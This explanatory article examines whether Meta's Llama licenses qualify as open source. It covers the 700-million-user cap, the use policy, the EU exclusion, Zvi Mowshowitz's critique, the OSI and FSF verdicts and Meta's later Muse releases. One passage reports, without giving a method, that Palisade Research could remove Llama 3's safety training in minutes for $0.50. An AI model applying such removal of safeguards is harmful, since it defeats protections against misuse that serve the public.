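# Is Meta's Llama open source? Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to the label

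## What Meta released and what the Llama license allows

Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which Meta released in several versions between 2023 and 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outsiders download the models and run them on their own computers, and it called them open source. From the second version on, Meta released them under its own license, the Llama community license, which requires the largest companies to ask permission and forbids a list of uses. People disagree about whether models released on these terms are open source. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer whose newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* covers AI weekly, objects to the label. He calls Meta an "open weights" company and argues that license terms of this kind burden only the people who obey them.

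A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with a fairly short program, or modify it by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning). Companies that keep their weights secret sell access over the internet, so they can see what customers do and cut them off. A company that publishes its weights gives up both abilities. Meta tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a Llama model that somebody else has downloaded, unless that person sends the material to Meta or publishes it.

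"Open weights" describes any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the license and however little the developer reveals about the training data. "Open source" is a stricter term that comes from software, where source code is the text that programmers write. Under its usual definition, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains, anyone may use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. The OSI approves licenses against a list of criteria called the Open Source Definition. It faults Llama on points 5 and 6, which bar discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavor. In October 2024 the OSI added a standard for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition, which also requires code and information about the training data.

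Many open source projects use a standard permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licenses are short and allow almost any use, including commercial use, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright and license notices. A lawyer who has read Apache 2.0 once knows what it permits in every project that uses it. Meta uses its own license for Llama and has changed it from version to version.

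### The grant of rights

Meta released the first Llama in 2023 for research use only. Llama 2 came out on July 18, 2023, under the first community license, which allowed commercial use. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024, Llama 3.2 that September and Llama 4 in April 2025.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) set out the terms in nearly their final form. A person accepts them by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the models. Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the models and to build new works on them. The right is non-transferable. It is also non-exclusive, so Meta can grant it to others. Whoever modifies Llama owns the modifications. A hospital could download the weights, fine-tune them on its own records and sell the result to other hospitals without paying Meta.

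Up to this point the license resembles a permissive one. The differences lie in the conditions that follow.

### The user-count cap

Under Section 2 of the license, a company with more than 700 million monthly active users must request a separate license, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Until Meta agrees, the company has no rights to the model, even to experiment with it.

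The license applies the threshold once for each version, on the day Meta releases it, using the user count from the previous calendar month. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the relevant count is for June 2023. A firm that had 750 million users that month must ask Meta for permission to use Llama 2, even if it later shrinks to 600 million. A start-up that had 5 million users that month can keep using Llama 2 without asking, even if it grows to 800 million by March 2025. But it would need permission to use Llama 4, because Meta released that version on April 5, 2025, and the start-up's count for March 2025 is above the threshold.

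A company needs Meta's special permission only if its platforms already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. Few companies are that large, and each company knows on release day whether it will ever need permission for that version. Summaries often omit the date. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, for example, mentions the 700 million threshold but not when users are counted. Read that way, the rule would let a successful customer outgrow its license, and businesses would have to consider that risk when planning to use Llama.

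The user count covers all of a company's products, whether or not they have anything to do with Llama. Meta's FAQ mentions visitors to an internet service as well as customers for software or hardware. The count also includes affiliates' users, so a firm with 400 million users whose sister company has another 350 million is at 750 million and has to ask Meta for a license. Neither the license nor the FAQ settles whether a person who uses both firms' products counts once or twice. Section 2 doesn't apply to a company that receives Llama from another licensee as part of a finished product, so even a very large company can buy software that contains Llama.

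Meta had included the same clause in its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) and kept the release-date test in the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, updating the date for each version.

### Forbidden uses

Every licensee must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The license incorporates the policy by reference, so breaching the policy breaches the license. The Llama 4 policy prohibits, among other things, passing off the model's output as human work and generating fake reviews. It also requires developers to tell end users about any known dangers of their system.

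Other prohibitions rule out entire lines of legal work, most clearly the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that runs the grid for the city of Burlington. The company may not use Llama to help manage the grid, but it may use Llama for tasks unrelated to operating the infrastructure. This applies whether or not the company is officially certified as an infrastructure operator. Researchers, government agencies and others whose plans fall under a prohibition can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

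### Labels, names and outputs

A company that distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must include a copy of the license and display the words "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or piece of documentation. In one of Meta's examples, a developer publishes a four-page article about a new tool and mentions Llama only on the last page or in a footnote, which Meta does not consider prominent enough. Copies of the model must also include a text file with a copyright notice.

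The naming rule also covers models that contain no part of Llama. If a developer trains its own model on text generated by Llama 3.1 and distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama", though the developer need not label it "Built with Llama".

This rule replaced a stricter one. The Llama 2 license had no "Built with Llama" label and no naming rule, but it forbade licensees to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. A developer who had Llama 2 write ten thousand practice questions and then trained a different language model on them violated the license. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3 and lifted it with Llama 3.1, on condition that the new model has "Llama" in its name. For developers who use one model to train another, that was the largest loosening in the license's history.

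### Developers in the European Union

The last big restriction concerns multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Under the Llama 4 use policy, Meta does not grant the rights in section 1(a), the basic permission to use, copy and modify, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta repeats the notice in its model card for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025) and describes that model as multimodal, so the clause applies to it. The Decoder reported that Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act. By Meta's account, the use policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 already had the exclusion, though news coverage treated it as new with Llama 4.

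End users are exempt, so a person in Lyon may use an app that an American company has built on Llama 4, and the company may sell it there. For businesses, the restriction depends on where the company is based, not where its staff work. Meta explains some odd results of this in its FAQ. A company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work on the multimodal models, but one of those developers, if domiciled in the EU, may not download the same model at home for a private project. Any affiliate of the company that is based in the EU may not take part in the development at all.

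The table shows how the main terms changed. The second column gives the month whose user count determines whether a company must ask Meta's permission.

| Version and release | Month that decides the 700 million cap | Using outputs to improve other models | "Built with Llama" label and naming rule | Multimodal rights for people and firms based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 18, 2023 | June 2023 | Forbidden | Neither | No such clause |
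| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | June 2024 | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Both | No such clause |
| Llama 3.2, September 25, 2024 | August 2024 | Same as 3.1 | Both | Withheld |
| Llama 4, April 5, 2025 | March 2025 | Same as 3.1 | Both | Withheld |

### What happens on a breach

Meta may end the agreement if a licensee breaks any of its terms, and the licensee must then delete the models and stop using them. The license also ends on the day a licensee sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. Licensees must cover Meta against claims that third parties bring over their use of the models. Disputes go to the courts of California. These remedies are all legal, and Meta has no technical means of switching a model off once the weights are on someone's machine.

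Meta describes these terms less firmly in its FAQ than in its marketing. It answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they come under a "bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no. On the same page, it also refers to a "permissive license" with certain restrictions, though programmers don't use "permissive" that way. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog of software licenses, classifies the Llama 2 license as "Proprietary Free".

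### The Muse models

A year after Llama 4, Meta stopped publishing the weights of its newest model. On April 8, 2026, it announced Muse Spark, the first release from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still reported concern among the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

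Meta released the first open weights in the new family on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Unlike the Llama license, Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license has no user-count cap, no list of forbidden uses and no rule about naming models trained on its outputs. The license would let an electric company run its grid with Glimmer, or a firm with a billion users build on it without contacting Meta first.

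Meta also said in August that it would later release the weights of a much bigger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* took this to mean that the model would "go open source". Meta released the weights on October 15, 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch, whose tools developers use to fine-tune the model, confirms in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that it is the same model line. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at any one step.

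In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it is releasing Muse Spark Open's weights under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. The license is not Apache 2.0. Copies that others redistribute carry the same license, as the tag on Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* shows.

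*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports the model's main license terms, several of which resemble Llama's. Products must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and military and critical infrastructure uses are prohibited. Llama's size limit was based on users, but the new one is based on revenue and applies only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service, running it on their own servers for paying customers. These companies need a separate agreement with Meta once they pass $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months. A hosting firm with $25 million in revenue would therefore need one, while a software maker with $500 million that ships the model inside its own program pays no fee. The threshold is low enough to cover fairly small hosting firms, which Llama's cap never affected.

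Of the two Muse models with open weights, only the smaller has a standard license. This time, Meta's announcement describes the model, Muse Spark Open, as "open-weight" and never as open source. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, still uses the term "open source". *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang expects open source AI to dominate the field, but that he said Meta generally does not open source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, shortly before Muse Spark Open and has kept it closed.

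## Mowshowitz's objection and how it works

Mowshowitz has made two complaints about Meta and openness. The first is that Meta keeps too much secret to be called an open source company. The second is that the terms of Llama's license hold back the companies that obey them and so help those that don't. He makes these points in different places and never combines them into an argument that the license disqualifies Llama as open source.

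### The remark about the label

Mowshowitz's remark about the label comes from *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), a long review he published when Meta released Llama 3.1 that July. Zuckerberg had argued that American labs could not keep their models out of China's hands for long and might as well publish them. Mowshowitz replied that companies can protect secrets, and that Meta does. He wrote that even Meta is "an open weights AI company", not an open source one, because it wisely keeps plenty of internal details private.

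The remark is an aside in an argument about security. Mowshowitz approves of the secrecy and brings it up to show that Zuckerberg doesn't act on his own theory. He doesn't define open source there or mention the license. Elsewhere in the post he uses the term loosely. Zuckerberg had announced multimodal models for everywhere except the EU, and Mowshowitz answered that people in the EU would use them too, since "that's how open source works".

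Mowshowitz's conclusion follows from Meta's secrecy only if an open source AI company has to publish how it builds its models as well as the weights. He doesn't state this premise, but it is natural for anyone who thinks of weights as a compiled program, which users can run without seeing how its makers produced it.

In his April 2024 post on Llama 3, Mowshowitz does not directly say that the license makes the label "open source" wrong. That post would be the best place to say so, because it discusses both the license and an interview that Zuckerberg had just given. Mowshowitz considers the license there only for its effect on competition, and he switches freely between "open source" and "open model weights".

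One of the two complaints can apply to a model without the other. Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 license, so the complaint about license terms doesn't apply to it. But if Meta keeps Glimmer's training methods to itself, the complaint about secrecy applies to Glimmer as much as to Llama. A company could also do the opposite, publishing all its methods and data but releasing the model under Llama's license.

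### The argument about the license

Mowshowitz first made the license argument in that April 2024 post, while Meta was still training the largest Llama 3 model. He named China and Chinese companies as the obvious winners if Meta published its weights, and he didn't expect them to pay Meta anything, whatever the license required. Meta could enforce its terms against American companies, which might then fall behind foreign rivals who "dare Meta to attempt enforcement". He had the same worry about the rule, since lifted, against using Llama to train other language models. He got one detail wrong when he wrote that big companies have to pay. The license only requires them to ask Meta for permission, and Meta decides whether to charge a fee.

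In July 2024 he added that Meta's conditions forbid most of the uses that closed models' terms forbid. He saw no reason to think the conditions would stop people, especially people overseas. For some of those uses, he thought it was good that they wouldn't.

Mowshowitz makes his objection most fully in a few short paragraphs of his April 2025 review of Llama 4, under the heading "Llama the License Favors Bad Actors". He calls the license "rather obnoxious" and lists the user-count cap, the required acknowledgment of Llama, the naming rule and the acceptable use policy. He argues that such requirements give an advantage to overseas companies and governments, especially Chinese ones, that "can and will simply ignore such rules". In his view, they handicap American companies, and European ones even more, because those get no license at all. He concludes that Meta should "be open, or be closed."

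Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once people have downloaded the weights, Meta cannot take them back.
2. Meta can therefore enforce its terms only through the courts, and anyone whom the courts cannot reach loses nothing by ignoring them.
3. Companies that obey the terms give up uses, time or money.
4. American and European companies mostly obey, and they compete with Chinese companies that don't.
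5. The terms therefore handicap American and European companies against Chinese ones.

This arrangement is a reconstruction from the three posts. Mowshowitz says outright that a release cannot be undone, that foreign rivals will ignore the rules and that American companies will bear the burden. He mostly implies the role of the courts, in his remark about enforcement, and he assumes that the two groups compete.

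Technical safeguards are no more effective than legal ones once the weights are released. Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, as saying that Palisade could remove the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50.

The license terms formally apply to Chinese companies too. Murrell (2023), in *Llama Beans?*, reported that Stefano Maffulli, the head of the OSI, counted ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that the Llama 2 license shuts out, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The advantage that Mowshowitz describes comes entirely from uneven enforcement, which a company's nationality only roughly predicts. ByteDance had a good deal to lose in an American court when Llama 4 came out, because it owned TikTok, which had a large American business. A Chinese company that sells only in China has much less to lose.

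### Three parties under the same terms

Suppose an American company had 900 million monthly users in March 2025 and wants to build Llama 4 into its messaging app. Its user count is over the cap, so it needs Meta's permission. The company will either ask for permission or choose another model, because hundreds of employees would know if it ignored the rule, and Meta could sue in California and demand that it take the feature down.

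Large companies that asked have generally reached an agreement. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that Meta had deals for Llama 2 with "basically all these major cloud companies" and wanted a share of the revenue when they resold the model. Sherwood News reported that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were among the 25 Meta partners offering Llama 3.1 at its release. For companies like these, the handicap is having to negotiate and perhaps give Meta a share of their sales. But these deals cover hosting, so they don't show what Meta would ask of a rival that wanted Llama for its own messaging app.

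Suppose a German software maker with 200 employees wants to fine-tune Llama 4 to spot faults in photographs of machine parts. It is far too small for the cap to apply, but the EU exclusion denies it a license, and the standard terms don't let it get one by paying a fee or displaying a label. The company could download the weights anyway without Meta noticing, but it would have to hide the model's origin from customers and investors who ask. Its American competitor can legally build the same product and sell it in Germany, so the company is at a disadvantage against American firms as well as Chinese ones.

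In 2024 Mowshowitz predicted that people in the EU would use the models whatever Meta wrote, and in 2025 he described European companies as handicapped. Both can be true, because hobbyists and careless firms can use the models while careful firms avoid them.

The third party is a foreign government that wants to run its national power grid with Llama 4. Meta's use policy forbids this, just as it forbids the electric company in Burlington to do the same. The government's engineers get the weights from a download page, or from somebody who already has a copy, and run them on their own machines. Meta could sue if it found out, but it would struggle to collect anything from a state that refuses to cooperate. The government and Burlington don't compete for customers, but only Burlington goes without the model, because it respects the terms and has to write to Meta and wait for an exception.

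### Why a critic of open weights wants fewer restrictions

Mowshowitz worries about companies publishing the weights of the most capable models. In his July 2024 post, he warned that if Meta kept publishing ever stronger models, one of them would eventually be dangerous, and that Meta's tests would very likely miss the danger.

License terms do little about that danger, because the people who cause it ignore licenses. Mowshowitz makes this point explicitly about misuse in the Llama 4 review. The terms do reduce the benefits, which come largely from businesses that read contracts. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a dangerous customer, and an unrestricted release at least gives everyone the full benefit. This is probably the reasoning behind "Be open, or be closed", though he doesn't spell it out.

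His other concern is national security. He thinks publishing the weights of strong models already helps Chinese developers catch up, and that terms slowing only American companies would help them further.

Mowshowitz wrote that he was fine with the 2024 release itself. In April 2024 he estimated the probability that publishing a model of that size would be safe, in its direct effects, at above 99% but below 99.9%. When the model came out in July, he called it "99%+ to be safe enough" and expected it to do more good than harm, setting aside America's position relative to China. He was troubled by the precedent, and he favored a limit on how capable open models may be, not a ban. He thought the Llama 4 models were so poor that their license hardly mattered, but wrote that if they were good, the problem with the terms could be "a rather big deal".

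### How well the argument holds up

The user-count cap, the first term on his list, affects very few companies. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of companies were using Llama for free, including Goldman Sachs, AT&T and Accenture. Fortune (2023) had described the cap as a move to lock out rivals, but several of those rivals, such as Google, have strong models of their own and don't need Llama. Most developers seem untroubled by the dispute. Matt Asay wrote in *The future of open source will be messy* (InfoWorld) that they don't seem to care who polices the term "open source".

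If "handicapping American companies" refers to the cap, it is true of only a handful of them. The labeling rule and the use policy, by contrast, apply to every licensee, and the European exclusion covers every company based in the EU. A label is easy to add, so the use policy is the term most likely to stop a project at an American business of ordinary size.

The cap affects few companies, which weakens the case that the terms do much damage, but Llama still isn't open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023) bases its objection on the ban on discrimination, and a license that excluded even one company would violate that ban.

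Another objection is that the terms may do some good. They can deter a company that has assets to lose, even though they don't deter criminals, and many useful rules work only on people who can be punished. A bank that would never knowingly break a contract may still be careless, and Meta's use policy requires it to tell customers about known dangers of its AI system. If much of the everyday harm from AI comes from law-abiding companies that cut corners, the policy prevents some of it.

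Mowshowitz's argument therefore holds only if the terms burden lawful users more than they prevent harm. That is easy to believe of the cap and the naming rule, which have no obvious safety purpose. Zuckerberg told Patel the cap was a way to get a share from companies that resell Llama, and it can serve that purpose even if every company in China ignores it. The use policy is harder to judge, and Mowshowitz doesn't weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. One drawback is vagueness. Murrell quotes Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, who found the list of prohibited behaviors "very expansively written" and open to subjective application. A cautious legal department may therefore forbid uses that Meta would have allowed.

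The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought Llama's terms could put lawful users off in practice. By April of that year Llama had serious competition from other open-weight models, including Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and he wrote that its license might be "the deciding factor for using something else". In a second interview with Patel that month, Zuckerberg said that Meta hadn't seen companies turn Llama down over the cap and that the complaints came mostly from "open-source purists". Neither man gave figures, and Zuckerberg was talking about the cap while Willison was talking about the whole license. A company that quietly chose Qwen would also have had no reason to tell Meta.

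Zuckerberg added that Meta would have to reconsider if people began avoiding Llama because of its license. Meta did choose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed that license as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". But two months later Meta went back to a restrictive license for the much larger Muse Spark Open, so Glimmer is weak evidence that Meta has changed its mind.

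Competition also limits how much harm the license terms can do. An American company that dislikes them can use a DeepSeek model under the MIT license, giving up only whatever advantage in quality Llama has. By Mowshowitz's own estimate, Llama 4 has none. But the license would then be pushing American companies toward Chinese models, which would hardly reassure someone with his worries about China.

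The license terms may be wise or foolish, depending on whether they deter the right people and what drawbacks they have, but that doesn't determine whether Llama qualifies as open source. A license with excellent effects could still fail the Open Source Definition.

A more basic difficulty is that it is unclear whether Meta owns any rights in the weights that it can license. In *Case-in-Point*, a discussion on the OSI's forum of Zuckerberg's views, a contributor wrote that in some jurisdictions the results of AI training certainly fall outside copyright, and that it remains unclear whether open source licenses for them are valid. Copyright generally protects works that people create, whereas a computer produces the weights by an automatic process. Where no copyright exists, copyright law doesn't require anyone to get Meta's permission to copy the weights, so Meta has to rely on contract.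 A company whose employee clicked "I Accept" has plainly entered into a contract, but someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to one, even though under the license mere use counts as acceptance.

If the doubters are right, the imbalance Mowshowitz describes is larger than he suggests. In some countries, people who ignore the terms would not be breaking any law, while a careful company that clicked to accept them would still be bound by them.

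The doubt is relevant to the label because it raises the question of whether a copyright license is the right test for weights. It applies equally to models under Apache 2.0 but does little harm there, because users who turn out not to need permission lose nothing by having it. Llama's restrictions would still bind everyone who had accepted them. The OSI judges a license by the terms the publisher offers, and Llama's terms discriminate whether or not a court would enforce them.

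## The Open Source Initiative's verdict and Meta's defense

To qualify as open source, a license must satisfy all ten points of the Open Source Definition. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative announced that the Llama 2 license fails two of them, and it asked Meta to correct its description of the model. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which the Initiative published in February 2025, extended the verdict to Llama 3.

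### Llama against the Open Source Definition

Point 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups. The user-count cap violates it by treating the largest companies differently from everyone else. The OSI doesn't dispute that Meta may want to hold back competitors, but says a license written for that purpose isn't an open source license. Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* quotes Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, on the clause: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

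The clause on the European Union also breaks point 5, because it gives developers in the EU fewer rights than developers elsewhere. The exclusion covers only the multimodal models and does not apply to end users, so the OSI overstated it in 2025 when it wrote that Llama 3.x excludes everyone in the EU.

Point 6 bars restrictions on fields of endeavor, and Meta's acceptable use policy is a list of such restrictions. The OSI's reason for the rule is that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel now runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets, and a cautious author listing forbidden uses in the early 1990s might have ruled out all three. Meta's policy restricts work on controlled substances, so a laboratory studying opioids to find a treatment for addiction would have to work out whether the restriction covers its research.

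The OSI objects even to the rule that users must obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Suppose a newspaper uses Llama to sort leaked documents in a country that forbids reporting on the army. The newspaper would risk prosecution even if it used open source software, but using Llama would also breach its contract with Meta.

In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which has campaigned for users' control over software since the 1980s, found that the Llama 3.1 license is not a free software license and told people not to use it. The OSI endorsed the finding, though the FSF applies its own test, which begins with "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes the FSF's complaint that the license gives Meta powers that only elected lawmakers should exercise. An open source license doesn't excuse anyone from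 the law, but it leaves enforcement to the state, where the FSF thinks it belongs.

Neither of the OSI's posts cites point 7, which requires that everyone who receives a copy get the same rights without needing another license. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a programmer and Fellow of the Python Software Foundation, added it to the list in July 2023. If a small firm fine-tunes an open source model and passes it to a messaging company with 900 million users, the messaging company automatically gets the same rights. With Llama, the messaging company has to apply to Meta for a license, unless it receives the model inside a finished product.

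Point 7 adds little to the verdict, since the cap already fails point 5, but it shows how users depend on Meta. In *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open* (Chan and Hays, 2023), Maffulli of the OSI says that someone tackling a problem that affects hundreds of millions of people might have to ask Meta for permission, and would have nobody to ask if Meta no longer existed. The release-date rule weakens his example, because a project that grows past the threshold later never has to ask, but the example still holds for an organization that was already over the threshold on the release date.

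Hatfield-Dodds had a further complaint, that the Llama 2 license hampered research on AI safety. In an exchange that appears in *All of Rudi's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, he listed projects that the ban on improving other language models ruled out:

- having Llama 2 grade another model's answers and training that model on the grades, a method that researchers use to study how to make models follow written principles;
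- having Llama 2 label the patterns that researchers find inside smaller models, if the labels help to improve those models;
- training another model on text from Llama 2, as a cheap first test of whether a technique works.

Mowshowitz expected many individuals to do these things anyway, and thought the risk fell mainly on organizations that Meta might want to sue. Meta removed most of this problem with Llama 3.1 by allowing developers to train other models on its outputs. The change made the license more useful to researchers but brought it no closer to the Open Source Definition, because the cap and the use policy stayed.

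### What the AI definition adds

The OSD was written for programs, and it requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. People disagree about what that means for a language model. Hatfield-Dodds thought weights might qualify, because developers who adapt a model usually start from its weights and don't want to repeat the training. Others regard the training data as the source and the weights as the compiled program.

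Both views have some merit, because programmers edit source code to change a program and read it to find out how the program works. Weights are good for changing a model, but they reveal very little about what data the developer trained it on or left out.

The OSI responded with the Open Source AI Definition. According to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), the definition carries over four freedoms from software: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms practical, a developer must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

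The definition allows training data to stay private. If a hospital trains a model on patient scans that it is not allowed to publish, it can still meet the definition by releasing the weights, the code, and a description of where the scans came from and how its staff selected and labeled them. Another hospital could then repeat the work with its own scans.

Some critics think this is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible". He argued that developers program a neural network by training it on data, so allowing them to withhold the data allows them to withhold the source code. He suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the open source label had co-opted the OSI. He accepted that medical data raises a real difficulty, and proposed calling partly open models "open weights".

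Maffulli denied in the comments below the post that the definition allows secret training data, and said that developers must release all the data they can legally share. But the clause he quoted requires information about the data, and a developer could satisfy its wording with a full description and no dataset. Schneier is therefore right that the data may stay private, though a developer must still describe it.

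Another reader of the post pointed out that a description of the data is little help if the developer gathered it by dubious methods, because anyone rebuilding the system would have to use the same methods. Someone else thought a stricter rule would leave the public with nothing, since much of the data is probably illegal to redistribute.

The FSF asks for more than the OSI does. In April 2026 it criticized "responsible AI" licenses, which forbid certain harmful uses much as Meta's policy does. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's list of what users need to control their own computing, which includes the complete training inputs, the code, the training settings and the trained model. The hospital's model would meet the OSI's standard but not the FSF's.

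The disagreement doesn't support calling Llama open source. Schneier himself described it as open source "in name only", and the OSI wrote in 2025 that nobody needs the new definition to see that Llama fails to qualify. Some companies may not use Llama without permission, so it fails the first of the four freedoms regardless of the training data question.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models and the Linux comparison

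Meta's fullest defense from this period is Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes a passage in which he writes that open source will give more people access to AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and spread the technology "more evenly and safely across society". He also argues that open systems are safer because many people can examine them, and that America's advantage over its rivals lies in openness.

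Zuckerberg's main precedent was Linux. Companies once sold competing proprietary operating systems, but Linux, which was free and which anybody could improve, went on to run much of the world's computing. He expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama as the standard. He admitted in an interview at the time that he had predicted this shift before and had been wrong.

Mowshowitz replied that Linux is safe for reasons that won't hold for much more capable AI. People who run Linux servers want them to be secure because a flaw mostly hurts them, and when they fix it for themselves, they make the system safer for others too. But the person running an AI model may profit from behavior that harms other people. A gang that uses a model to write fake emails from banks doesn't want anyone to repair the model's safeguards, however many experts inspect it.

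Mistakes in Linux are also easier to correct. When somebody finds a security hole, the maintainers publish a fix, and most users install it to protect themselves. A developer can't repair a published model this way, because people who want the dangerous version will keep it.

Mowshowitz was equally unimpressed by the argument about America's lead. He wrote that Linux is "a great thing", but that nobody maintains it to keep America and its allies ahead in operating systems, and that it won't do so.

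Mowshowitz's reply is stronger against future models than against Llama. Criminals use Linux too, but few people think its developers should have kept its code secret, because the benefits far outweigh the harm. How well the comparison applies to an AI model depends on how much damage a user can do with it. He worried less about Llama 3.1 than about what Meta might release later.

Zuckerberg's point about scrutiny also has some merit, because outsiders who download a model can run experiments that its developer might not allow on a hosted one. But the Llama 2 license prohibited some of the experiments on Hatfield-Dodds's list, so Meta's terms limited a benefit that Zuckerberg later claimed for openness.

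### Does any of this justify the term?

All of these are reasons to publish weights, and they would be just as strong or weak if Meta called Llama "open weights". When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it called the model "open-weight" and again argued that everyone should have access to the best models and that open releases help safety research across the field.

The comparison with Linux counts against calling Llama open source. Anyone, including the largest companies and power grid operators, may run Linux for any purpose, which helped it spread widely. Zuckerberg was claiming the benefits of a kind of license that Meta had chosen not to use.

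In its first defense of the Llama 2 terms, in 2023, Meta hardly mentioned the label. A spokesperson told Chan and Hays that the license was a "bespoke commercial license" that balanced open access with protections against misuse. Preventing misuse could justify the use policy, if the policy works, but not the cap. And people usually contrast open source with commercial licenses that a company writes for its own product.

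When the OSI published its AI definition in October 2024, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't cover the complexities of current AI models.

The statement is partly right. The OSI and the FSF disagree about training data, and in 2023 the OSI left open whether the term "open source" can properly apply to a language model. But they agree that people must be free to use the system for any purpose, and Llama's license does not allow that. To defend the label, Meta would need a definition that Llama meets and a reason for others to accept it.

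In *Case-in-Point*, a contributor to the OSI's forum suggested that Zuckerberg may think the OSD covers source code licenses and doesn't apply to language models, which would leave Meta free to use "open source" in another sense. This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with the Linux comparison, which suggests the software sense of the term.

Meta had also previously treated license terms as relevant to whether a model is open source. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, testified under oath that Meta had not made the first Llama open source, and pointed out that the model's terms didn't authorize commercial use. If a ban on commercial use can disqualify a model, publishing the weights isn't enough, and Meta has to explain why the restrictions on Llama 2 and its successors don't disqualify them too.

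The Llama 3.1 license calls the model "proprietary" in its definition of the licensed materials, as Mitchell (2024) shows in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, which marks the changes between the two versions. This is weaker evidence against the open source label than it looks, because lawyers often use "proprietary" to mean only that somebody owns a thing, and open source programs have owners too.

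Meta has a better argument from common usage. Many people already call any downloadable model open source, and words can change their meaning whether or not a nonprofit approves. Even readers of a technical site can lose track of what Meta claims. In the Slashdot discussion of the FSF's finding, one commenter insisted that Meta claimed only that Llama was open weights, and another replied by quoting "open-source AI models" from Meta's own website.

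But if "open source" covers both Apache 2.0 and the Llama license, an electric company can't tell from the term whether it may use a model to run its grid. Maffulli made a similar point in 2023, when he said that governments and large institutions rely on the established meaning. "Open weights" already describes Llama accurately, so there is no need to widen the meaning of "open source" to cover it.

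The OSI has mostly answered Meta with public statements, events and educational work. In the forum thread *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one participant urged the OSI to send letters enforcing its trademark but noted that the trademark covers a specific service. It would therefore give the OSI little power to stop a company from using the ordinary words "open source" to describe a model.

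### Where the OSI and Mowshowitz part ways

Mowshowitz and the OSI both deny that Meta is doing open source, but for different reasons. The OSI objects to the license. Mowshowitz calls Meta an "open weights" company because of the details it keeps private. His reason is closer to the OSAID's criteria, which require code and information about data, but he approves of the secrecy that the OSAID is meant to end.

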